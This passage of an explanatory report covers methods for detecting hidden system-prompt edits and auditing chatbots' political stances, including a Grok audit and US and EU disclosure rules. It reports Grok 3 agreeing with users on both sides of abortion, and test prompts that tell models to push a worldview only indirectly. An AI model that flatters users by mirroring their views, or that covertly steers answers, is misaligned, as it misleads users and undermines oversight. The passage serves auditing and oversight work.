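5. Report a change if fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a similarity as low as the real one.

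In tests on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, the method distinguished changed from unchanged prompts 95% to 100% of the time. The changes added a religious outlook or sympathy for a conspiracy theory. The conspiracy prompts instructed the model to express its views only indirectly, and the questions covered general politics, so the method could detect an influence that a reader might miss.

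Kröger and Barkett also tested the method on the prompt xAI had published for Grok 4, which they edited to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The method detected the edit in all 37 comparisons and raised no false alarms in 13 comparisons between identical prompts. This is good evidence that it can work with a long prompt. But all 37 comparisons used the same edit, which inserted the worldview in several places, so the test provides little evidence of how well the method detects subtler changes.

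The method is so sensitive that even a spelling mistake in a system prompt can trigger an alarm, so an alarm shows that the answers changed but not that their politics did. Regular monitoring also produces false alarms. A group that checked 20 topics every week at the 5% significance level would expect about 52 false alarms a year if nothing changed. It would need to correct for repeated tests and have a person or judge model compare the content of the answers.

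Timoneda's audit measures content directly. In 7,500 conversations with six systems, a scripted user revealed a view on a topic such as abortion, asked for the system's opinion, then pressed twice for a direct answer. The judges scored stance from 0 to 10 and recorded refusals separately.

The audit found that Grok had changed between a February 2026 test of Grok 3 and a July 2026 test of Grok 4.3. Grok 3 mostly refused to take a position on abortion, but when it took one, it agreed with users on both sides. On a scale where 10 means abortion should be legal in all cases, its answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 no longer moved towards liberal users, and its answers to them averaged between 3.9 and 4.7. It still agreed with strongly conservative users, with an average of 0.8.

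If refusals had counted as neutral, the average would have moved only from 5.1 to 4.7, hiding most of the change. Timoneda could not tell whether xAI intended the change or it was a side effect of other training decisions. The audit also used Grok's API, where the consumer app's instructions may not apply, so its results may reflect the models more than the app's system prompt.

Grok 3 is no longer available for testing, so the comparison was possible only because Timoneda had saved its answers. Outside auditors therefore need to collect answers before they know which change they will investigate.

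### What the law requires companies to disclose

US federal purchasing rules give companies a reason to disclose system prompts, but don't generally require it. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July, covers language models that federal agencies buy. According to LegisTrack, the order's implementing guidance must let vendors comply by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations.

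The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued that guidance on 11 December 2025. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) quotes its neutrality rule, which bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A vendor could therefore argue that a slanted instruction is acceptable if users can easily read it.

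OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Contracts must require compliance, and agency staff must have a way to report answers that break the rules. Agencies have to ask vendors for four things:

- an acceptable use policy;
- model, system or data cards, which summarise matters such as training, risks and test results;
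- resources for users;
- a way for users to give feedback.

None of these is the system prompt. ExecutiveGov reports that agencies may also ask about training, evaluations, controls for organisations and changes made by third parties, and the answers could include details of a system prompt. But the vendor gives this information to the agency, not to the public. The guidance exempts national security systems. It expires on 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*.

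Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a particular problem for prompt edits, because a vendor could test one version of the prompt and later use another. An agency could reduce this risk by requiring notice of every edit and running its own fixed set of test questions.

Rules elsewhere don't require prompts to be public either. Timoneda notes that the EU's AI Act requires transparency and management of serious risks from general-purpose models but doesn't regulate their political content, while China's rules require AI output to uphold "core socialist values". The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI does ask developers of the most capable models to include the system prompt in a report to the EU's AI Office. This lets the regulator check the prompt but doesn't help independent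 auditors.
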